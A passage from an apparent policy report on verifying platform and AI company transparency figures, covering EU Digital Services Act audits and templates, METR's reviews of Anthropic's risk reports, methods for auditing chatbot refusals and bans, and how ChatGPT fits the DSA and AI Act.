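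The second round, in late 2025, looked better. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that negative opinions on the basic reporting duty fell from 31 to 22 percent. KPMG has a stake in the system, since it audits Amazon's store under the act. Such percentages also depend heavily on definitions. For the first round, Zornetta lists only three of the 19 services (16 percent) as non-compliant with this duty and another three as partly compliant, while KPMG's 31 percent corresponds to all six.

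Auditors still disagreed about how to treat investigations into a platform. In the second round, X's auditor gave no negative opinion on any individual obligation, but gave a negative opinion overall because of the Commission's investigations. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram responded to ongoing investigations by giving no overall opinion.

Wikipedia went from no negative audit opinions to the highest percentage of any service, but part of this change may come from how KPMG counted them. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every obligation in that article, so a single fault could count several times. Anyone comparing audit results across years therefore needs to make the same checks as for the original metrics, starting with the definitions.

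### Comparing reports with the DSA Transparency Database

When an online platform restricts content in the EU, it generally has to tell the affected user why. The DSA also requires it to send a copy of this explanation, called a statement of reasons, to a public database run by the Commission. Anyone can then compare the platform's periodic report with its individual statements.

Zornetta and other researchers found a contradiction in X's figures. X's transparency report listed 19,828 actions taken by automated means for breaches of its terms of service, but none of the statements X submitted to the database attributed a decision to automated means. At least one of these records must have been wrong or incomplete, though the comparison cannot show which. X's auditor still found that the company had met its duty to submit statements. Zornetta suspects that the auditor checked whether X was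 submitting statements but not whether they matched its report.

Few of the first auditors compared the two records systematically. The comparison became easier in early 2026, when platforms published their first reports using a common template. The template uses the same categories as the database, so researchers can look for discrepancies between the two on a large scale, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

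A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a company falsified its report. Between August 2023 and April 2024, Booking.com phased in its system for sending statements. A software bug stopped Apple from sending some statements about App Store reviews in September and October 2023. YouTube sent 14 percent of its statements later than its own four-day target, so a researcher who downloaded the data on the last day of a period would undercount them. In the second round of audits, KPMG noted duplicate statements, which would make the total too high.

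The two records can also agree and still be wrong, because the platform supplies both. Suppose it removes 1 million posts, but a fault keeps 50,000 of them out of its log. If it uses the log to write its report and to send its statements, each will show 950,000 removals, and comparing them will not reveal the error. Both records also leave out violating posts that the platform never restricted.

A record kept by an outsider is stronger evidence than a company's own. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children already keeps one of the child abuse material that AI companies report to it, and publishes yearly totals of those reports by company. A reader can add up OpenAI's figures for the two halves of a year and compare the sum with the center's total, allowing for differences in how each counts reports. Nobody outside the company keeps an equivalent record of bans or refusals.

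### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers collect their own evidence. Eligible researchers can study data already public on a VLOP or VLOSE, and since October 2025 vetted researchers have also been able to apply for internal data through a national regulator. They must be studying the systemic risks the act covers or the measures against those risks. In principle, a vetted researcher could ask for a sample of moderation decisions and relabel it, which neither the advisory group nor EY did.

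Researchers have had difficulty getting the data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly for obstructing research. It found that X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping its pages, and that X's application process created unnecessary barriers. The fine also covered X's advertising archive and the misleading design of its blue checkmarks.

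Zornetta recounts that X's first auditor, the consulting firm FTI, reviewed X's internal processes and found that X complied with its duty to give researchers access to public data, although the Commission had already accused X of breaching that duty. Researchers whose applications X had rejected would have been a better source of evidence than the company's description of how it handled applications. Even in the second round of audits, KPMG found no negative opinions on Article 40 for any platform. It added that limited testing and ongoing investigations had restricted what auditors could conclude.

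### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most extensive outside check of an AI company's safety claims in 2026 concerned the speed of the company's research. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed part of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the review, had access to internal data, and held about fifteen interviews with employees. Anthropic paid no fee but let METR use its models for free.

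METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Access to the private version of the risk report let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written internally. Publicly, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. An auditor checking only the arithmetic would have found no error in the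 public statement, but "roughly two" would have told readers more.

METR also made its own estimate from an index of benchmark scores. It found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Publishing this wider range was good practice because the confidence interval did not include the uncertainty from the choice of method. Meta could likewise show how its prevalence estimate changes under different labelling procedures.

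However, readers could not follow all of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to say whether redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

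This arrangement is much better than silent redaction, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it, and outsiders cannot tell how likely that is.

Reviews by the same organization can differ greatly in how much access the reviewers get. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another section of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, and it made no redactions. A reader who judged the two reviews by their redactions might prefer this one, although the other, which was heavily redacted, drew on far more evidence.

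METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, and published both the original and updated versions of its review, with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers could therefore see how METR's assessment had changed while Anthropic prepared to revise the report.

That February report also had a gap that a check of its calculations would probably have missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later disclosed having run 133 million conversations with contractors without its bioweapon classifiers. The company thought it very unlikely that this had increased real-world risk, but it raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. It also said that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist.

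Even a classifier that performs perfectly on every test will miss misuse in traffic it doesn't scan. An outside auditor should therefore start with a complete list of the products and internal tools that send requests to a model, and check which ones the classifiers cover. The auditor could then report the share of all conversations that the flag rate leaves out.

### Checking refusals, flags and bans

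None of METR's three reviews audited a refusal rate, a flag rate or a ban total. SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's models come closest to an audit of refusals, but SecureBio measured the models with its own prompts and did not verify OpenAI's calculations. A new measurement of refusals is often more useful than an audit, since outsiders can query the same model. They cannot remeasure flags and bans, which depend on private conversations and account records.

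The labels would be the hardest part to check. Suppose an AI company labels 100,000 random conversations and finds 50 violations, so it reports a prevalence of 0.05 percent. An outside team relabels those 50 and agrees with 45. It also relabels 5,000 of the conversations that the company considered harmless and finds one violation. This suggests that the company missed about 20 violations in the full sample, which would raise the estimate to 65 violations, or 0.065 percent. But that correction rests on a single example, and the company could plausibly have missed anywhere from 1 to about 110.

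To narrow this range, the team would have to read tens of thousands more conversations. Nearly all of them would be harmless, but the people in them would still lose some privacy, and some would have been discussing an illness or a divorce. Facebook did not give its advisory group access to user data, even though many Facebook posts are public. An AI company has a stronger reason to refuse because its users' conversations are private, though refusing would also conveniently limit how closely outsiders could check its figures.

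The company could ask users for permission to share their conversations with outside reviewers, but people with something to hide are less likely to agree. Suppose 60 percent of users agree, and 0.02 percent of their conversations are violations, compared with 0.095 percent among the rest. The true prevalence is 0.05 percent, but outsiders would find only 0.02 percent. They should use such a sample mainly to measure how often the company's labels are wrong, because that error rate probably differs less between the two groups than the violation rate does.

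Removing names and other personal details would protect users better, but it could also remove evidence that reviewers need. A romantic conversation may be acceptable with an adult but a serious violation with a 14-year-old. If the company deletes the user's age and school, an outside reviewer cannot tell whether the user was an adult. Reviewers could instead read the full conversations on the company's premises and take away only the labels they assign, though strangers would still be reading private messages.

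Outsiders can also test the labelling without reading any real conversations. They could write 300 conversations that break the rules and have the company slip them into its labelling queue unmarked. If the labellers catch 270, they miss 10 percent of violations of this kind. False alarms are harder to measure, because wrongly flagging even 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations can badly inflate a low prevalence estimate. A test with 3,000 harmless conversations would probably reveal only one or two errors at that rate, while a test with 100,000 would reveal about 50.

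Few companies would pay people to label 100,000 invented conversations, but the test is affordable if software does the labelling. The outside team would have to make its conversations as varied and messy as real ones. Otherwise, the software might label them more accurately than it labels real ones.

The privacy problem in checking bans depends on the reason for the ban. An auditor could check a ban for bulk sign-ups from account records alone, but would usually need to read the conversation to check a ban over something a person wrote. The company could ask everyone who appeals such a ban for permission to show the case to an outside reviewer. These reviews would show how often the company rejects an appeal that an independent reviewer would have upheld, which cannot be worked out from the published number of overturned bans. They would not measure the overall precision of bans, because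 the users involved would not be typical of everyone banned.

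## Reporting an AI chatbot under the EU Digital Services Act

The DSA requires companies to report how they moderate information that users provide, such as Facebook posts. A chatbot generates its own answers, so it is unclear how much of a company's work on chatbot safety belongs in these reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish DSA reports. OpenAI will soon face stricter duties, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026.

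### Which services must report

A service has more to report if it stores what users provide, makes it public or reaches a very large audience.

| Kind of service | What it must report |
|---|---|
| Intermediary service, which carries or stores other people's information | Once a year: orders from EU governments, its own moderation, complaints and its use of software (Article 15) |
| Hosting service, which stores information at users' request | Also notices from people who think something is illegal (Article 15) |
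| Online platform, which also makes users' information public | Also disputes that went to an outside body, and suspensions of repeat offenders (Article 24) |
| Very large online platform or search engine | The applicable figures twice a year, plus monthly users in each member state (Article 42) |

The smallest companies are exempt from the yearly report. Platforms and search engines also have to publish their average number of monthly EU users at least every six months, and the Commission uses these figures to identify services that have passed 45 million.

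One chatbot can fit several rows of the table. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, classify ChatGPT feature by feature. They argue that it is a hosting service because it stores prompts at users' request, which users make implicitly by relying on their chat history. It is also an online platform because paying users can write instructions for a custom version of ChatGPT, called a GPT, and publish it for any registered user. In their view, sharing a chat falls just short of making ChatGPT an online platform, because people need the link to find the chat. When ChatGPT searches the web, it acts as a search engine.

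Legal scholars still disagree about parts of this, including whether search engines are hosting services. But the feature-by-feature approach explains why a company may report on published GPTs and say little about private conversations, where most of its users spend their time.

### Filling in the templates

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced companies' own formats for transparency reports with two templates, one for numbers and one for text. Very large services report every six months, other services report on each calendar year, and both must publish within two months of the period's end. Very large services first used the templates for July to December 2025, so those reports were due by the end of February 2026.

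Suppose OpenAI finds a published GPT that writes insults about a user's classmates, and removes it for breaking OpenAI's rules. OpenAI would enter one measure on the sheet for its own terms and conditions, under "cyber violence" and then "cyber bullying and intimidation." It would count the measure in the column for removals and, if software alone had detected the GPT, also in the column for automated detection. If the creator complained and OpenAI changed its mind, it would record the reversal on the complaints sheet.

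When several categories fit, the company must choose the most specific one, so that the measure appears only once. It enters a zero if something could have happened but did not, and leaves the cell blank if it could not have happened. For example, a company that never pays its users leaves the cells for suspended payments blank. Separating zeros from blanks is useful because readers of voluntary reports often cannot tell whether a missing number means zero.

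The categories suit a chatbot less well. They include animal welfare, unsafe products and hidden advertising by influencers, but none specifically covers writing malware or helping someone make a biological weapon. A company would have to report a ban for either under a broader category, such as public security, and add its own subcategory. Two AI companies could easily choose different categories for the same misuse.

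The "own initiative" total is not a reliable basis for calculating a proactive rate, because it can include removals prompted by user complaints. A measure counts as own-initiative unless it follows an order from an EU government or a formal notice of illegal content. If a user complains that a GPT breaks OpenAI's rules, without using the route for illegal content, its removal can still count as own-initiative. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that these figures include both proactive and reactive enforcement. The analyst Maynard examined the first template reports of 24 very large platforms and found that none had used a narrower meaning, though the broader and narrower meanings can produce totals that differ by orders of magnitude.

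### Accuracy, precision and recall

The DSA requires companies to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. In the reporting templates, these are accuracy (the share of all decisions that were correct), precision (the share of flagged items that broke the rules) and recall (the share of violations that the software caught). Companies must report them separately for each moderation system, such as each classifier, and explain their choices.

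Recall improves on the proactive rate because it accounts for violations that the software missed. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures from the first reports.

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
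| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Accuracy is nearly useless when violations are rare. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100 percent even though its software missed almost half of the violations. YouTube's three figures for users' content are consistent if about 1.1 percent of the items broke the rules. Its software would then have caught about 16 of the 10,800 violations in a million items, and a classifier that never flagged anything would have had about the same accuracy.

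These figures do not prove that YouTube's software is far worse than TikTok's, because YouTube gave ranges instead of averages in this part of its report and the companies may have measured recall on very different sets of items. The regulation adds to the confusion by requiring recall "for automatically removed content." A company that examined only content its software had removed would find no missed violations, so its recall would be 100 percent by definition. To measure recall properly, a company has to examine content the software left up, but the templates do not specify how to choose that content.

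For the same reason, Facebook's 52 percent is not evidence of a tenfold improvement on the 3 to 5 percent its staff estimated in 2021. That estimate was a share of hate speech views, while the new figure combines many types of violation and may use a different unit.

An AI company should state how it found the violations in its test set. OpenAI published only recall for some GPT-5.6 safeguards. If those safeguards counted as content moderation under the DSA, the template would require precision too.

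### Does a refusal count as content moderation?

If a user asks a chatbot to write a phishing email and the model declines, whether the refusal belongs in a DSA report depends on how Article 3 of the act defines content moderation. The definition, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, covers activities aimed "in particular" at detecting and addressing illegal content, or information that breaks the provider's terms, "provided by recipients of the service." The recipient here is the user, who provided the prompt, whereas the email would have come from the model.

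On a narrow reading, the refusal does not count as content moderation. Lorente and Gardhouse discuss a 2023 argument by Hacker and colleagues that chatbot users request information but do not provide it, because the model produces the text. An email that the model declined to write would not have been information from a user, so there was nothing to moderate. The same applies if a classifier stops an answer halfway through. The user can also still read, edit and resend the prompt.

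A broader reading focuses on the prompt. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that a model's answers do not make ChatGPT a hosting service, but they consider prompts to be information that users provide and ask the company to store. They do not apply this to refusals, but someone could argue that a refusal addresses a prompt that breaks the company's terms. The words "in particular" suggest that the definition's list is not complete. Article 15 also requires companies to report "other related restrictions of the service," and a refusal is a restriction of some kind.

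The narrow reading fits the text better for a refusal the model learned in training, because the company has not detected a particular prompt and acted on it. A model may also decline for reasons unrelated to the company's rules, such as being unable to open a file. The broader reading is stronger when a separate classifier identifies a prompt as a violation and blocks it before the model answers.

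| Action | Whose information is affected? | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Banning an account over its prompts | The user's | Yes |
| Removing a published GPT | The user's | Yes |
| Disabling the link to a shared chat | The user's and the model's | Probably, since the user chose to share it |
| Blocking a prompt with a classifier | The user's | Arguably |
| Stopping the model's answer | The model's | Probably not |
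| A refusal learned in training | Nobody's, since the prompt stays in place | Probably not |

A model's answer can therefore enter the scope of the act when a user shares it. In its report for 2024, OpenAI listed preventing users from sharing a chat and disabling existing links among its moderation measures. The law treats the user as the source only of what they supply or choose to share, so the same harmful text may have a different legal status in a private chat than in a shared one.

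Counting refusals as restrictions would have practical drawbacks, since a platform generally has to send the Commission's database a statement of reasons for each restriction. If EU users sent a chatbot 500 million messages a day and it refused 1 in 1,000, it would refuse more than 180 million a year. Facebook sent the database about that many statements in the second half of 2025. Most statements about refusals would repeat what the chatbot had already told the user.

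Leaving refusals out distorts the figures in another way. If a company trains its model to refuse requests for phishing emails, fewer users may get far enough to be banned, so its count of measures falls. A company with a more compliant model may ban more users and appear to be moderating more strictly. A separate refusal rate would help readers interpret these counts without requiring the company to treat every refusal as a legal decision.

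### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, published GPTs, its developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. The previous year's report included a second forum but not Sora, and covered a period starting on February 17, 2024, when the act came fully into force. A comparison of the yearly totals would have to allow for these differences.

The cover letter to the 2025 report discloses several choices that affect how to read its numbers. OpenAI sometimes warns users before taking other action, and it counted these warnings as suspensions of the service. If it had sent 9,000 warnings and suspended 1,000 users, the table would show 10,000 suspensions. The template has no column for warnings to users, but OpenAI could have given the number of warnings separately in the space for explanations. A researcher combining tables from many companies could easily miss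 a disclosure made only in the cover letter.

OpenAI also counts each action against the same piece of content separately. Removing a GPT and closing its creator's account, for example, counts as two actions. OpenAI's total therefore does not measure the number of harmful items or users. The regulation's rule against double counting does not clearly prevent this, because it concerns items that fit more than one category. Facebook's figures had a similar problem when it counted a post and its photograph as two removals.

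The reported response times have a more serious problem. The template requires the median time the company took to act on a notice, but for each broad category OpenAI reported the median of the subcategory medians, without weighting them by the number of notices.

| Invented subcategory | Notices | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 2 hours |
| B | 20 | 50 hours |
| C | 5 | 90 hours |
| OpenAI's method | | 50 hours |
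| All notices together | 10,025 | About 2 hours |

Here the method makes OpenAI look slower than it was, but it would make the company look faster if the largest subcategory were the slow one. OpenAI could avoid the problem by calculating the median from the individual notices.

Even a correct median response time can hide notices that the company ignored, because the template allows companies to leave out cases in which they took no action. A company that acted on only 1 notice in 20, taking an hour each time, could report a median of one hour. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT's reporting route by reporting harmful answers, including dieting advice. Harmful advice is often legal, so complaints about it may not count as notices, even though they are among the few signs from outside the company that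 a chatbot's answers have gone wrong.

OpenAI received no DSA orders from EU governments in 2025, but it reports government requests for user data separately. For January to June 2026, it lists 620 requests for account details, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. Its main page does not break these figures down by country.

A low count of illegal content would be equally easy to misread. In 2024, OpenAI first checked whether content broke its own rules. It considered whether the content was illegal only if it broke none of them and someone had alleged that it was illegal. All of OpenAI's own-initiative moderation that year was therefore based on its terms. Many platforms do the same, so the sheet for illegal content may be nearly empty even for a service that removes a lot of it.

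The 2024 report, which covers a period before the templates became compulsory, also shows why fixed indicators of accuracy were necessary. OpenAI stated that a new version of its moderation classifier was 42 percent better on an internal test. The test measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how well a classifier catches violations without raising false alarms. A perfect score is 1. The score could have risen from 0.50 to 0.71, or from 0.65 to 0.92. OpenAI did not give the old score, the new score or any error rate, so readers could not tell how many GPTs it had wrongly removed or failed to catch.

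### Anthropic's report

Anthropic's first template report covers May to December 2025 and only certain features of Claude.ai. In its overview, Anthropic says the protections it trains into Claude fall outside the scope of the act, but describes them because they make users less likely to encounter harmful content. This applies the narrow reading of Article 3, under which Anthropic can report that Claude declines harmful requests without having to state how often.

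It is unclear from Anthropic's overview whether a blocked prompt counts as a measure. The overview lists "prompt classifiers" among the protections that apply outside the act's scope, but it also describes classifiers as part of Anthropic's enforcement and says the report covers the company's proactive detection systems. Anthropic could resolve this with a short list of the actions it counted and those it left out.

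Some of the reported moderation applies to web search rather than conversations. Anthropic directs its search provider to block web addresses that lead to illegal or prohibited material. Blocking one address could prevent thousands of harmful results or none, so a combined count of these blocks and account bans would mean little.

Anthropic says the format of the templates is "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai, and that it completed them where applicable and reasonably practicable. The complaint is fair, given the categories and the definition of moderation. But under the regulation, a report is incomplete if it omits parts without a specific and objective reason, so a general remark about suitability does not excuse any particular gap.

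The two companies' reports are difficult to compare. OpenAI's covers twelve months and lists ChatGPT as a whole, while Anthropic's covers eight months and only some features of its chatbot. Anthropic also gives no exact number of EU users, stating only that it was "well below" 45 million for the six months to October 2025. This shows that the stricter duties did not apply, but it is not enough to calculate bans per user.

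### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. In February 2026, the Commission hoped to decide whether to designate it by the end of March, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*. The Commission designated ChatGPT on August 31, when the average was 159.1 million, making it the third designated search engine after Google Search and Bing (PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026)). The latest average, for the six months to September 2026, is 185.6 million, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

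These numbers come from OpenAI, and the Commission publishes such figures without endorsing the method behind them. Self-reported figures can be badly wrong. Trujillo and colleagues point out that YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. An error of that size would not have affected ChatGPT's designation, because its number was more than three times the threshold, but it could determine whether a smaller chatbot is designated.

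The delay was partly legal. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT can do this, but it can also answer from its training. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued for judging a service by its function, regardless of whether it returns links or a written answer. Lorente and Gardhouse argued similarly, citing a recital of the EU's AI Act that mentions chatbots that search the web and combine the results into one answer.

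The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts, "including by searching the web," according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). This leaves open how much of the rest of ChatGPT the stricter duties cover. Suppose two people ask how much of a painkiller is safe to take, and ChatGPT searches the web to answer the first but answers the second without searching. Both answers could contain the same dangerous mistake, but only the first clearly involves a search engine.

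Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging service. However, Article 34 requires a designated company to assess risks from its service and "related systems," and they see a case for treating the chat function as one of these. That seems sensible because ChatGPT itself usually determines whether to search, so a company could otherwise exclude a risky type of question from the assessment by having the model answer it without searching.

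The additional duties begin around the start of January 2027, four months after the designation. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, publish a record of its advertisements, undergo yearly audits and give researchers access to data. It must also assess risks before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The law firm Slaughter and May expects this to be demanding for AI companies, whose models change often, and notes that there is little guidance. Breaches can bring fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue, according to Search Engine Journal.

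Refusal rates fit better in the risk assessment than in the transparency report, because the assessment covers the effects of the service's design, whether the user or the model wrote the harmful text. If OpenAI relies on refusals to reduce a risk to teenagers, it should have to show how often they work. But the act sets no standard test for this, so the company would still choose the test prompts.

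OpenAI will also have to publish its transparency report twice a year. Under the Commission's calendar, figures for January to June 2027 would be due by the end of August. Because ChatGPT is designated as a search engine, OpenAI does not have to fill in the template rows reserved for very large platforms, including the number of moderators and the accuracy of software in each official EU language. A single overall score could hide the fact that a safeguard works well in English but poorly in Estonian. The Commission could require those rows if it also designated ChatGPT as a platform because of its published GPTs, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many people use those GPTs.

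### What the templates fix

The first reports show real progress on problems that made earlier platform figures hard to compare.

| Earlier problem | What the templates change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Each company used its own format | Machine-readable files with the same columns | Some companies filled them in incorrectly |
| Each company used its own categories | A shared list | Misuse of AI fits it poorly |
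| Reports covered different months | Fixed periods and deadlines | Half-yearly reports for some services and yearly for others |
| Companies revised figures without explanation | Each new version must carry a date, reasons and a description of the changes | No duty to recalculate earlier periods when a definition changes |
| No figures for missed violations | Recall | Companies choose the set of items |

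Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) illustrates the rule on revisions. Snap published the first version in February and the second in April, and kept both available, so readers can check what changed. This was often difficult with voluntary reports.

Researchers can often correct mistakes in the files. YouTube supplied a link to a PDF where the template required user numbers, and TikTok used country codes for seven languages. Trujillo and colleagues consider missing information worse, because nobody can reconstruct it. YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat gave the accuracy of their software by country instead of language, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. Some companies' totals also contradicted their entries in the Commission's database.

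The European Commission's templates have no numerical column for prevalence. Companies must describe users' exposure to illegal or prohibited content, for instance as a percentage of all views, and, where applicable, estimate how many views such content gets before they act. They do this in a text field of up to 5,000 characters, where they also describe their detection methods. The templates don't require a particular sample size or a margin of error, so one company could give a careful estimate and another a few vague sentences. Software that compared only the numerical tables would miss both answers.

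This text field may be the best place in the report to include data about a chatbot's answers. It refers to content "on the service," which could include those answers, although the field concerns content moderation. OpenAI could use it to publish the share of ChatGPT's answers that break its rules, a figure it already forecasts before releasing a model. It could also publish refusal rates in a supplement. The regulation encourages but does not require companies to add further breakdowns and a document explaining their methods.

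### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly, so it avoids the question of who provided the text. Developers must keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses a systemic risk, its developer must also test it, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the authorities.

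A refusal rate would be natural evidence in those tests, but the AI Act does not require developers to publish it, use the same prompts as their competitors or repeat the measurement every six months. Unlike the AI Act, the DSA requires public tables on fixed dates, but those tables have no row for refusals, so a company could comply with both laws without publishing how often its chatbot refuses harmful requests.
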